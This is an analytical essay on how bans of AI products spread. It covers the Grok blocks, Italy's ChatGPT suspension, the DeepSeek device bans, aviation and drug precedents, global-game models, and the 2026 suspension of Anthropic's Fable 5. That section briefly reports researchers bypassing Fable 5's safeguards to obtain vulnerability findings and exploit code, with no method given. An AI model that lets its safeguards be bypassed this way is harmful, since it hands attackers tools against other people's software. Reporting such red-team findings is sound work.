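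The Philippines looks more like a follower. It announced its block even though X had promised hours earlier to stop Grok from undressing images of real people, according to AFP's *Philippines says plans to to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026). "We cannot make decisions based on announcements," said Renato Paraiso of the national cybercrime centre in Khaleej Times' *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*. When the government lifted the block, it noted that Grok's images had already prompted action in Indonesia and Malaysia, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

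The Philippines had little to lose by joining the other two countries. The responsible ministry considered Grok's presence in the country relatively small, according to *Firm behind chatbot Grok reaches out to DICT amid possible ban*. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) found that the block covered Grok's own website but left the chatbot available inside X, where the images had spread. That makes the block easier to explain as a public stand, or as pressure on xAI, than as protection. But officials invoked the country's own 2012 cybercrime law, as Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) reported, so imitation is not the only possible explanation.

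Reports disagree about when Indonesia restored access to Grok. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, told a parliamentary commission on 26 January that it was still blocked, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), published the same day, wrongly included Indonesia among the three countries that had restored access by that weekend.

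Carmona (2026), in *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*, reported that Alexander Sabar, an official in Hafid's ministry, described Grok's conditional return on 31 January. The Indonesian National Police's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp's Compliance Commitment* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026) both date the start of the return to 1 February.

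The blocks on Grok lasted 5 days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. The Philippines lifted its block after several agencies had assessed the new safeguards. Malaysia did so after a meeting with X and confirmation that the company had added protections (Wong, 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*). Indonesia wanted a written commitment and, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, threatened to block Grok again if X broke its promises. Indonesia kept its block for nine days after Malaysia had lifted its own, so Indonesian officials were not simply copying their neighbours when they restored access.

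### Why other governments did not block Grok

Several governments acted against X or Grok that month without blocking either:

| Government | Action |
|---|---|
| India | Ordered X on 2 January to review Grok and report back within 72 hours |
| France | Prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X |
| United Kingdom | The media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January |
| California | The attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January |
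| European Union | The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January |

National regulators had all seen much the same images, so a common shock cannot by itself explain why only three neighbouring countries imposed blocks. In *Grok*, Trajano (2026) argues that the three shared political incentives, concern for their international reputation, and experience in blocking pornography and gambling sites. That experience gave them legal powers and procedures they could use at once. Trajano doubts that religious conservatism was the reason, because other conservative societies did not act as aggressively.

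Laws in Europe made blocking slower. Ofcom's investigation could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's qualifying global revenue, but blocking the site would require a court order (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Under the Digital Services Act, suspending a service is a last resort that also goes through a court. Britain also had a diplomatic reason for caution, since its response to Grok had already caused a row with the United States.

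India did not impose a quick ban, even though its government can order a block itself and has blocked hundreds of apps, including TikTok in 2020. Experience with blocking is therefore not sufficient for a quick ban, though it may be necessary. According to Indian officials, X responded to the order by removing thousands of posts and deleting hundreds of accounts, which achieved part of what a block might have.

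X's changes to Grok probably also discouraged further blocks elsewhere. In mid-January the company announced that Grok's account on X would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users. It limited some other image requests only in places where such images are illegal. The first change also covered countries that had imposed no block, so other governments had less to gain from a block just as they were deciding whether to impose one. To that extent, the blocks were strategic substitutes. But Europe's slow procedures would have produced the same dates even if X had changed nothing.

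Grok's survival was never in doubt, so no government had to fear being left with a failing product. A government might still have found a block easier to defend after Indonesia and Malaysia had acted, or expected several blocks to put more pressure on xAI than one would. Either motive would be a weak form of complementarity, and the Philippine decision fits both.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT alone

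In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, a far more popular chatbot, after a data breach exposed users' conversations and payment information. No other European authority joined it. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, the authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy, although it maintained that it complied with European privacy law. It restored the service about four weeks later, after fixing several of the violations the authority had identified.

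This case is a good test of the common-shock explanation. Authorities across the European Union enforce the same privacy regulation and could all read about the same breach. Each could have acted on its own, because OpenAI did not yet have a European headquarters, which would have put one country's authority in charge. Ulrich Kelber, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, said that Germany could in principle block ChatGPT too. If most regulators had thought the breach alone justified a suspension, several should have imposed one within weeks.

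Spain opened an investigation rather than copy Italy's suspension, and on 13 April the European authorities set up a joint task force, which gave cautious regulators an alternative to copying Italy or ignoring it. European law also has procedures for extending one country's restriction to others, but nobody used them here. OpenAI's changes further reduced the pressure to follow Italy. To return to Italy, it added a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data in training, so other authorities benefited from Italy's suspension without disrupting their own users.

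The Italian authority's reputation may also have limited its influence. It had restricted the companion chatbot Replika about two months earlier, and it would be among the first to act against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. Other regulators learn less from a suspension by an agency that acts this readily than from one by a more reluctant agency.

### DeepSeek and bans on government devices

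DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its app became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States a week later. Governments then imposed restrictions that headlines often called bans, but most of them applied only to officials:

| Place | Date in 2025 | Who had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy and NASA | Late January | Their own personnel |
| Italy | 30 January | DeepSeek itself, from processing Italian users' data |
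| Taiwan | 31 January | Government agencies and critical infrastructure |
| Texas | 31 January | State employees, on government devices |
| Australia | 4 February | Federal government bodies |
| South Korea | 5–6 February | Several ministries |
| New York and Virginia | 10–11 February | State employees, on government devices |
| South Korea | 15 February | New users, who could no longer download the app |

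In a device ban, the government acts as a customer, deciding only what its own employees may use. Only Italy and South Korea restricted the public's access. South Korea let people who already had the app keep using it, and downloads resumed there on 28 April.

The Italian and South Korean data protection authorities both questioned DeepSeek before acting against it. The Italian authority acted after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, an answer the authority called completely insufficient. DeepSeek admitted to the South Korean authority that it had not fully considered the country's privacy law before launching there. These exchanges are enough to explain both measures, even if neither authority imitated the other.

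The device bans also have an obvious common cause. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that the company stored users' data in China, and on 29 January the security company Wiz revealed that a DeepSeek database containing chat histories had been open to the internet. Any security official could draw the same conclusion from those facts.

Officials also had a precedent, since Taiwan, Australia, Texas and Virginia had all barred TikTok from official devices by 2023. They could apply familiar rules to a second Chinese app. Similarly, American insurers could file the same AI exclusion within months because one company had written the forms. The bans also caused little disruption, because few offices could have come to depend on an app that had been popular for only a week or two. Governments may have watched each other as well, but a shared concern, a ready-made rule and little disruption can explain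 most of the timing.

The bans posed little threat to the underlying model. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power could run a copy without sending data to China. A company running its own copy lost almost nothing when Australia removed the app from official phones. In a run, each departure gives the remaining users more reason to leave. This complementarity is weak for a published model, even if many governments distrust its developer.

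Sweden's more recent restriction was also aimed at officials. On 26 October 2026 the government stopped its employees from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude because of concerns about data processing, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026). Other governments could have acted on the same concern, but none appears to have copied the measure by early December. Six weeks is a short time for a government to change its computing rules, and copying Sweden would probably disrupt more work than banning DeepSeek did, because many more officials now use ChatGPT and Claude daily.

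### The Boeing 737 MAX

Bans spread much faster in aviation. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, then Canada and the United States on 13 March.

Two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were a severe common shock, and some regulators would have grounded the 737 MAX on that basis alone. China's regulator noted that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The European regulator acknowledged it did not know the cause of the second crash but could not rule out a link to the first.

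A common shock does not fully explain why so many authorities acted on 12 March, because investigators had published hardly any new technical evidence since the day before. Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the American regulator, said that day that he saw no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no foreign authority had supplied data to justify it. If he was right, the foreign bans conveyed other regulators' judgment but no new facts. Regulators could discount China's decision because China was in a trade dispute with the United States, but they could not easily dismiss the decisions of Singapore, Australia and Britain on such grounds.

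Canada and the United States said they acted on better evidence. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, cited satellite tracking data showing similarities between the two flights. The American regulator cited refined satellite data and new findings from the crash site. Both countries may also have felt pressure because they were almost alone in not having acted, but the new data would have given them a reason to act even without that pressure.

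Unlike most AI bans, a grounding also directly reduces a product's value in other countries. Once Europe had closed its airspace to the 737 MAX, airlines elsewhere could no longer fly it on European routes, and some flights had to turn back. An airline or regulator that still believed the aircraft was safe therefore had less to gain from keeping it in service. This complementarity was real, but the order of events does not show how much it mattered alongside the crashes and the fear of a third.

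Investigators later found that the same automated flight-control system had contributed to both crashes, so the regulators who acted before they had proof were right. The regulator that had certified the aircraft, and presumably knew it best, was among the last to act.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine in Europe

In March 2021 several European countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. Denmark, Norway and Iceland paused it on 11 March, Ireland and the Netherlands on 14 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain on 15 March. Britain, Belgium and Poland kept using it.

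In some of these decisions, regulators learned from one another. Ireland's advisers recommended a pause after Norway reported new cases of serious clotting, evidence Ireland did not have from its own patients. Germany acted partly on its own data. Its vaccine regulator had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the brain's veins among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one.

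Italy's decision fits complementarity better than any other case here. On 14 March its medicines agency said that alarm about the vaccine was unjustified. The next day it suspended the vaccine, saying this was in line with measures in other European countries. The agency's director, Nicola Magrini, then told the newspaper *La Repubblica* that the choice was political and was made because Germany, France and others had suspended the vaccine. The agency had apparently not changed its opinion of the vaccine's safety, but continuing to use it had become less attractive. If an Italian patient had died of a clot while Germany and France were waiting for more evidence, Italy's government would have found it much harder to defend itself.

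The European Medicines Agency was already reviewing the evidence for the whole European Union, which gave national regulators a natural point to end their pauses. On 18 March it concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, though it could not rule out a link to rare clots. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccinations the next day. Denmark continued its pause and dropped the vaccine from its national programme in April.

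The agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect on 7 April, so the countries that paused early had responded to a real danger. Countries still disagreed about whether that danger outweighed the protection the vaccine gave during a pandemic. An AI regulator could face a similar choice over a medical tool that occasionally causes serious harm but prevents more.

### Drugs that only some countries withdrew

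The 737 MAX and the AstraZeneca vaccine are famous partly because so many regulators acted in the same week. Most harmful drugs have left the market much less uniformly. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed drugs that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn between 1953 and 2013:

| Where the drug was withdrawn | Drugs | Share |
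|---|---|---|
| One country only | 179 | 39% |
| Two or more countries, but not worldwide | 240 | 52% |
| Worldwide | 43 | 9% |

Withdrawals were slow as well as patchy. The median gap between the first report of a harmful reaction and the first withdrawal anywhere was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. A first withdrawal was therefore usually not a reaction to fresh news, and regulators elsewhere often did not follow it.

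Weak evidence may explain part of this. In 71 per cent of cases, the best evidence behind a withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients and cannot easily show that the drug caused the harm. Two competent regulators could read the same reports and disagree. They could also agree about the harm but decide differently because only one country had a good substitute for the drug.

The figures probably exaggerate how often regulators failed to follow one another, since a country cannot withdraw a drug that was never on sale there. The review's comparison of continents assumes that once one country had withdrawn a drug, every other country on that continent should have followed. But some of the gaps are real, and *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* documents drugs that stayed on official lists of the medicines a health system most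 needs after other countries had withdrawn them.

African countries are the most puzzling case for the idea that regulators learn from each other. The review by Onakpoya and colleagues found 309 drugs withdrawn somewhere in Europe but only 63 somewhere in Africa. Many African regulators could do little to monitor side effects themselves, so they had the most to gain from copying a better-equipped agency. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that African regulators withdrew fewer drugs because they coordinated less and had weaker monitoring systems. Even copying requires staff to follow foreign decisions, check whether the drug is sold at home and enforce a ban. A small country's AI regulator could face the same problem if a system it had licensed lost its approval abroad.

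Publicity probably helps bans to spread, because ministers find it harder to wait when they know voters have heard about bans in neighbouring countries. But publicity isn't enough on its own, since both Grok and ChatGPT were in the news worldwide. Aviation and medicines regulators also have long-established channels for sharing safety data, and in both famous cases they could pause the product while a recognised body investigated. AI regulators had fewer such arrangements in 2023, and Europe's task force on ChatGPT had to begin from nothing.

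The drug records could also help show whether withdrawals spread through learning or for other reasons. If regulators respond to each other's evidence, drugs withdrawn after randomised trials should have been withdrawn in more countries than drugs withdrawn after case reports. If regulators mainly respond to the number of other countries that have acted, the type of evidence should matter much less. The review recorded the evidence and the countries for each drug, so researchers could make this comparison, but they would first need to establish where each drug was on sale.

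## What happens when one large institution withdraws first

The governments that blocked Grok or barred DeepSeek could each close at most one market to the product. A government with legal authority over the developer, or a cloud company through which many customers reach a model, can restrict an AI system's use far more widely with a single decision, and smaller institutions take that into account when making their own decisions.

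### A global game with one large player

*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds a large trader to a global game about attacks on a fixed exchange rate. (The title refers to the financier George Soros.) The large trader controls a share λ of the money available for an attack, and many small traders control the rest. As in the standard game, the attack succeeds if the share of the money used to attack reaches the currency's strength, θ. Each trader has a private estimate of θ, and the large trader's estimate may be more or less accurate than the others.

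A trader who attacks a currency wants it to fall. The results therefore carry over to an AI system only if the large institution, once it has withdrawn, wants the system to fail. A regulator that considers a product dangerous may be in this position, since it looks isolated if it withdraws approval and everyone else carries on. Suppose such a regulator gains 3 by withdrawing if the system then fails, and loses 1 if the system survives. The small institutions have the same invented payoffs as in the earlier example, so without a large player the threshold is 0.75. When all private errors are very small, the formulas in the paper give these thresholds:

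| What the large institution does | Threshold if it has 20% of the support | Threshold if it has 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at the same time as the others, poorly informed | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Decides at the same time as the others, well informed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Withdraws first and in public, poorly informed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Publicly stays, poorly informed | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Withdraws first and in public, well informed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
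| Publicly stays, well informed | 0 | 0 |

An institution is well informed here if its private error is far smaller than the small institutions' errors, and poorly informed if that error is far larger.

The 0.80 in the second row is the sum of two withdrawals. At the threshold, three quarters of the small institutions withdraw, just as they do without a large player. The small institutions provide 80 per cent of the support, so this removes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the total. The well-informed regulator can see that withdrawing its own 0.20 will bring the system down, so it withdraws too, which brings the sum to 0.80.

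A system of strength 0.78 therefore fails, although a regulator with a fifth of the support could not bring it down alone. It fails because the small institutions expect the regulator to withdraw, so they abandon stronger systems than they otherwise would. They cannot predict a poorly informed regulator in this way, and with these payoffs such a regulator does not change the threshold until it has more than a quarter of the support.

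Giving the large player better information always raises the threshold, but making it bigger may not. Corsetti and colleagues could not rule out that a slight increase in size sometimes lowers the threshold when the large player is still fairly small. They did show that, when private errors are very small, the threshold is never lower with a large player than without one.

The visibility of the large player's move matters most. In a version of the model where players can see earlier moves, small players prefer to wait, because they lose nothing by waiting and may learn something. The large player prefers to move first, because others may follow. If the large player is well informed, the small players ignore their own estimates and copy it, so its size no longer matters. A public move by a poorly informed large player has less influence, because the others learn little from it about the system's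 strength, but they still see what that player has done. With 20 per cent of the support, such a player raises the threshold to 0.80 by withdrawing and lowers it to 0.60 by staying.

Most large customers would rather their AI supplier survived. Corsetti and colleagues note that a large investor with substantial holdings in a currency would make attacks less likely, although it would join one that looked likely enough to succeed. In the AI example, such a customer would get 1 by staying with a system that survives and nothing by leaving. If it is well informed and provides 20 per cent of the support, it will stay whenever its own decision would save the system. The system can then fail only if enough small institutions leave, so the threshold falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. This calculation adapts the model and does not appear in the paper. A system of strength 0.70 would survive with this customer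 but fail if it depended only on small institutions.

A large institution can end the system by withdrawing alone if its share is at least as big as the system's strength. The other institutions then lose access whether or not they trusted the system. An observer who counted them all as having withdrawn would mistake one institution's decision for a cascade.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

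Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for general use, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
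| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again |

The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company could therefore comply only by cutting off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

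The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm or deny this when members of Congress asked. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had assessed the risks itself, but that other departments had not reviewed the order.

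Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the government did not at first publish the order or its reasons. Outsiders could not easily tell, then, whether the department knew something they didn't. In the model with visible moves, whether the large institution knows more determines whether small ones follow it blindly.

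The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. The Commerce Department had for years advised companies that remote access to software was not an export.

The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint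 research.

Millions of users lost Fable 5 on the same evening because Anthropic was obeying an order from the Commerce Department, the only party that had decided against the model. Customers had no choice, and at least one sued to get the model back. According to Mayer Brown, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order.

### Did customers leave Anthropic?

Customers could still decide whether to keep using Anthropic's other models, so a run could have started with those models. Some observers expected one abroad, and a few days into the suspension Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might drift towards alternatives from their own countries.

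Spending records from Ramp, an American expense-management company, show no exodus at home. Three of its monthly letters, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, give the share of American businesses that paid each developer:

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% (up 1.4 points) | 39.5% (down 0.1) |
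| July | 43.5% (up 1.1) | 39.7% (up 0.2) |
| August | 43.8% (up 0.3) | 39.8% (up 0.1) |

June is a weak test, because a business that paid in the first week and cancelled on the 13th could still count as a customer for the month. July is a better test, and Anthropic again gained more customers than OpenAI. But a business counts as a customer however little it pays, so the table would not show whether any business had halved its spending.

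Data from Slash, another finance company, suggest a temporary dip in Anthropic's share of spending on AI platforms. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) puts that share at 48 per cent in June, slightly behind OpenAI's, and 68 per cent in July. The suspension could explain part of the low June share, but Slash's figures are volatile. Its index of total AI spending fell by about 40 per cent between May and June, then more than doubled in July, and the loss of a model that had been on sale for three days cannot have caused swings that large.

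Revenue growth would also limit how large any run could have been. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third. If customers who provided a tenth of the second quarter's revenue had all left, revenue from everyone else, including new customers, would have had to rise by 63 per cent. If customers who provided half had left, it would have had to nearly triple. Growth on that scale could hide a small run, but it would be hard to reconcile with a large one.

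Among the heaviest users of AI, the top 1 per cent of businesses in Ramp's data, median monthly spending per employee fell 9.7 per cent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. But that figure covers all AI developers, and Ramp pointed to summer holidays and falling prices. The average price businesses paid for AI models had dropped 41 per cent from its peak in March, after Anthropic and OpenAI cut their prices.

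It is harder to tell whether users returned to Fable 5 itself, because it had little time to gain users before the suspension. In its first month back, it made up only 6 per cent of the tokens (units of text) that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic, and 11.4 per cent of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, attributed Fable 5's low share to its price, which was twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

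The other spending figures fit that explanation. Opus 4.8, an older model, took 28 per cent of July spending on Anthropic's models (Ramp figures reproduced in Willison, 2026), so many customers were choosing a different Claude model rather than a different company. Some may also have avoided building on a model that the government had already stopped once. Spending data cannot show how much of the shift was due to that worry and how much to price, but a survey of Anthropic's business customers could.

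None of these spending records covers foreign businesses specifically. Ramp's data is on American companies, so it cannot show whether a German bank, for example, moved to another supplier. Foreign businesses had the most reason to leave, because the order had singled them out by nationality and a future order might last longer than 18 days.

Other institutions with the power to restrict Anthropic mostly seem to have wanted the models back. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allied countries whose cyber capabilities had suffered from losing access to the models, and mentioned no allied government that imposed a restriction of its own. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also lost Fable 5 until Anthropic could restore it. All three companies then joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for judging how serious a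 bypass is. Even Amazon, whose researchers had found the flaw, worked with Anthropic to review it.

The restriction did reach a competitor, OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had agreed to this at the government's request, so one large institution was again responsible. As a result, most customers who might have left Anthropic in June could not yet buy its main rival's newest model.

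Corsetti and colleagues' result about visible moves implies that the reaction would have been much larger if Commerce had been a well-informed player in the paper's sense. Customers had several reasons not to treat it as one. The department had objected to two new models, not to Anthropic as a supplier, and Anthropic had published a detailed reply. The flaw also threatened other people's software more than the companies paying for Fable 5. A bank using Claude to write code had little reason to stop just because someone else might misuse a different model. And as long as Anthropic's survival was not in doubt, no customer had to leave for fear of being the last.

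### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon had stopped trusting Anthropic three months earlier, for a different reason. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused the day before. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

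The designation also affected the Pentagon's other contractors. The department ended its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on department work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, contractors could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The restriction did not cover their other work, so an aircraft maker could ban Claude from its fighter programme and keep using it for airliners. Some firms may have found it simpler to drop Claude everywhere, but nobody appears to have published a count.

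This was an instruction to contractors on defence work rather than an example they could choose to follow. Civilian agencies had more freedom, and several kept working with Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company described ten weeks of close work with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and White House offices on the executive order about advanced AI that President Trump signed in June, all while the Pentagon's designation was in force. The Pentagon itself had continued to pursue a contract with Anthropic immediately after issuing the designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the administration had also planned to cut all government ties with the company, but a California judge had blocked that plan by early April. Without that ruling, civilian agencies might have had to leave as well.

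Private businesses did not follow the Pentagon in any visible number. In April, the month after the designation, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business adoption for the first time. Ramp's figures, which Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) cites, put it at 34.4 per cent of businesses against 32.3 per cent. (Both companies' figures for the summer are so much higher that Ramp may have changed its method in between.)

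This comes close to a test proposed earlier, in which a large customer leaves for reasons unrelated to the product's quality. The Pentagon's stated fear was that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. That is a serious concern for an army, but a hospital can learn almost nothing from it about how well Claude reads medical records. Businesses that looked to the Pentagon's decision for information about Claude therefore had little reason to leave. Under complementarity, some should have left anyway because Anthropic had lost a customer. The growth in April suggests that this effect was weak. But this is not a demanding test, because the Pentagon was probably too small a customer for its loss to put Anthropic's other services at risk. An appeals court described the financial harm to the company as "relatively contained".

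The courts have reached opposite conclusions, because the Pentagon issued two designations under two different laws. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, explains that Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts:

| | Designation under defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Designation under the 2018 supply-chain security law (Section 4713) |
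|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (28 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported the ruling as a victory for the company, but the ruling did not affect the second designation. In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). That ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

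Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation stands. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude ended on 2 September, so even if Anthropic wins, it may have to replace whatever the Pentagon and its contractors have installed.

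## The speed of collapse and recovery

The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, while the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline in one evening. The standard global game cannot explain such differences in speed because its players decide only once, at the same time. Institutions around an AI system can reconsider every month, and their next decision depends on what they have learned since the last one.

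### After a system survives a scare

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) lets players decide repeatedly whether to attack a target. As in the standard game, the target falls if the share of players attacking it reaches its strength, θ. If it survives, each player receives another private estimate of θ and decides again. Players can see that the target survived, but not how many others attacked.

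If a system survives a first round of withdrawals that would have brought down any system weaker than 0.30, everyone knows that it is at least that strong, and knows that the others know it too. In the standard game, the argument for a single threshold starts from players so pessimistic that they would withdraw whatever the others did. After the first round there are no such players, so it is always possible that nobody withdraws again.

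A second run requires new information. Take the earlier AI example with a public signal of 0.90, a public error of 0.3 and a private error of 0.2, where staying gains 1 if the system survives and loses 3 if it fails. The threshold in the first round is 0.30, so a system of strength 0.60 loses 2 per cent of its supporters and survives. What can happen next depends on how much better the institutions' private information becomes:

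| Private error in the next round | Systems that a second run could bring down |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (nothing new) | None |
| 0.17 | None |
| 0.15 | Strength below 0.59 |
| 0.10 | Strength below 0.68 |
| 0.05 | Strength below 0.72 |

The system of strength 0.60 is safe for a while, then in danger again, although its strength never changes. When an institution is unsure of its own reading, the system's survival reassures it greatly by showing that the strength is above 0.30. Once the institution has an accurate reading of about 0.60, it learns little from that survival.

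The danger of a second run returns abruptly when the private error falls below about 0.16. No second run is possible above that level, but just below it a run could bring down any system weaker than about 0.52. Even then, institutions may all stay, because staying is also an equilibrium. Angeletos and colleagues call the safe periods "tranquility" and the dangerous ones "distress". Tranquility lasts longer if new information arrives slowly. A larger failed attack is also more reassuring, because only a stronger system could have survived it.

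In this example, a system stronger than 0.75 survives any number of runs. Strength can therefore determine whether a system eventually falls without determining when it falls or how many scares come first.

Public news can also end a quiet period, since a sufficiently bad report always makes another attack possible. A loss of strength in the target can end one too, and a severe enough loss makes an attack inevitable. If players know roughly how many attacked last time, one attack can immediately follow another, because a large failed attack suggests that the target only just survived.

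An AI provider that has survived a scandal could expect a similar quiet period, but probably a shorter one, because providers replace their models every few months and surviving with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. Survival also shows only that a system is viable, not that it is safe.

### How a network loses its members

Players in this model can attack again after a failed attempt, as currency speculators can. A hospital that has cancelled a contract is usually gone for some time, and the product may be worth less to those who remain. In *Strategic Network Abandonment*, Lera and Haupt model this kind of decline. Each member i of a network chooses how much effort, x, to put into it, and receives

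U_i = αx_i − ½x_i² + βx_i Σ_j A_ij x_j.

The first term is the direct benefit of the effort and the second is its cost. The third is the benefit from working with other active members, where A_ij is the strength of the link between members i and j, and β is the strength of complementarity.

A member's best effort is α plus β times the combined effort of its neighbours, weighted by the links. Solving this for all members together gives

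x\* = α(I − βA)⁻¹**1**,

where I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. Each member's payoff is then half the square of its effort. A member does well if it has active neighbours, and better still if those neighbours have active neighbours of their own. The solution requires β to be small enough for these indirect effects to fade with distance.

Members leave when an alternative outside the network is at least as good as staying:

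1. Calculate every member's payoff.
2. Improve the outside alternative until it equals the lowest payoff, at which point the member with that payoff leaves.
3. Recalculate the payoffs of those who remain, and remove anyone who would now do at least as well outside.
4. When nobody else wants to leave, improve the alternative again.

Suppose a large hospital shares data through an AI system with two clinics that don't work with each other. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and links of strength 1, the hospital's payoff is 1.90 and each clinic's is 1.26. When an alternative worth 1.26 appears, both clinics leave. While they were there, the hospital would have turned down any alternative worth less than 1.90, but without them its payoff drops to 0.50, so it leaves too.

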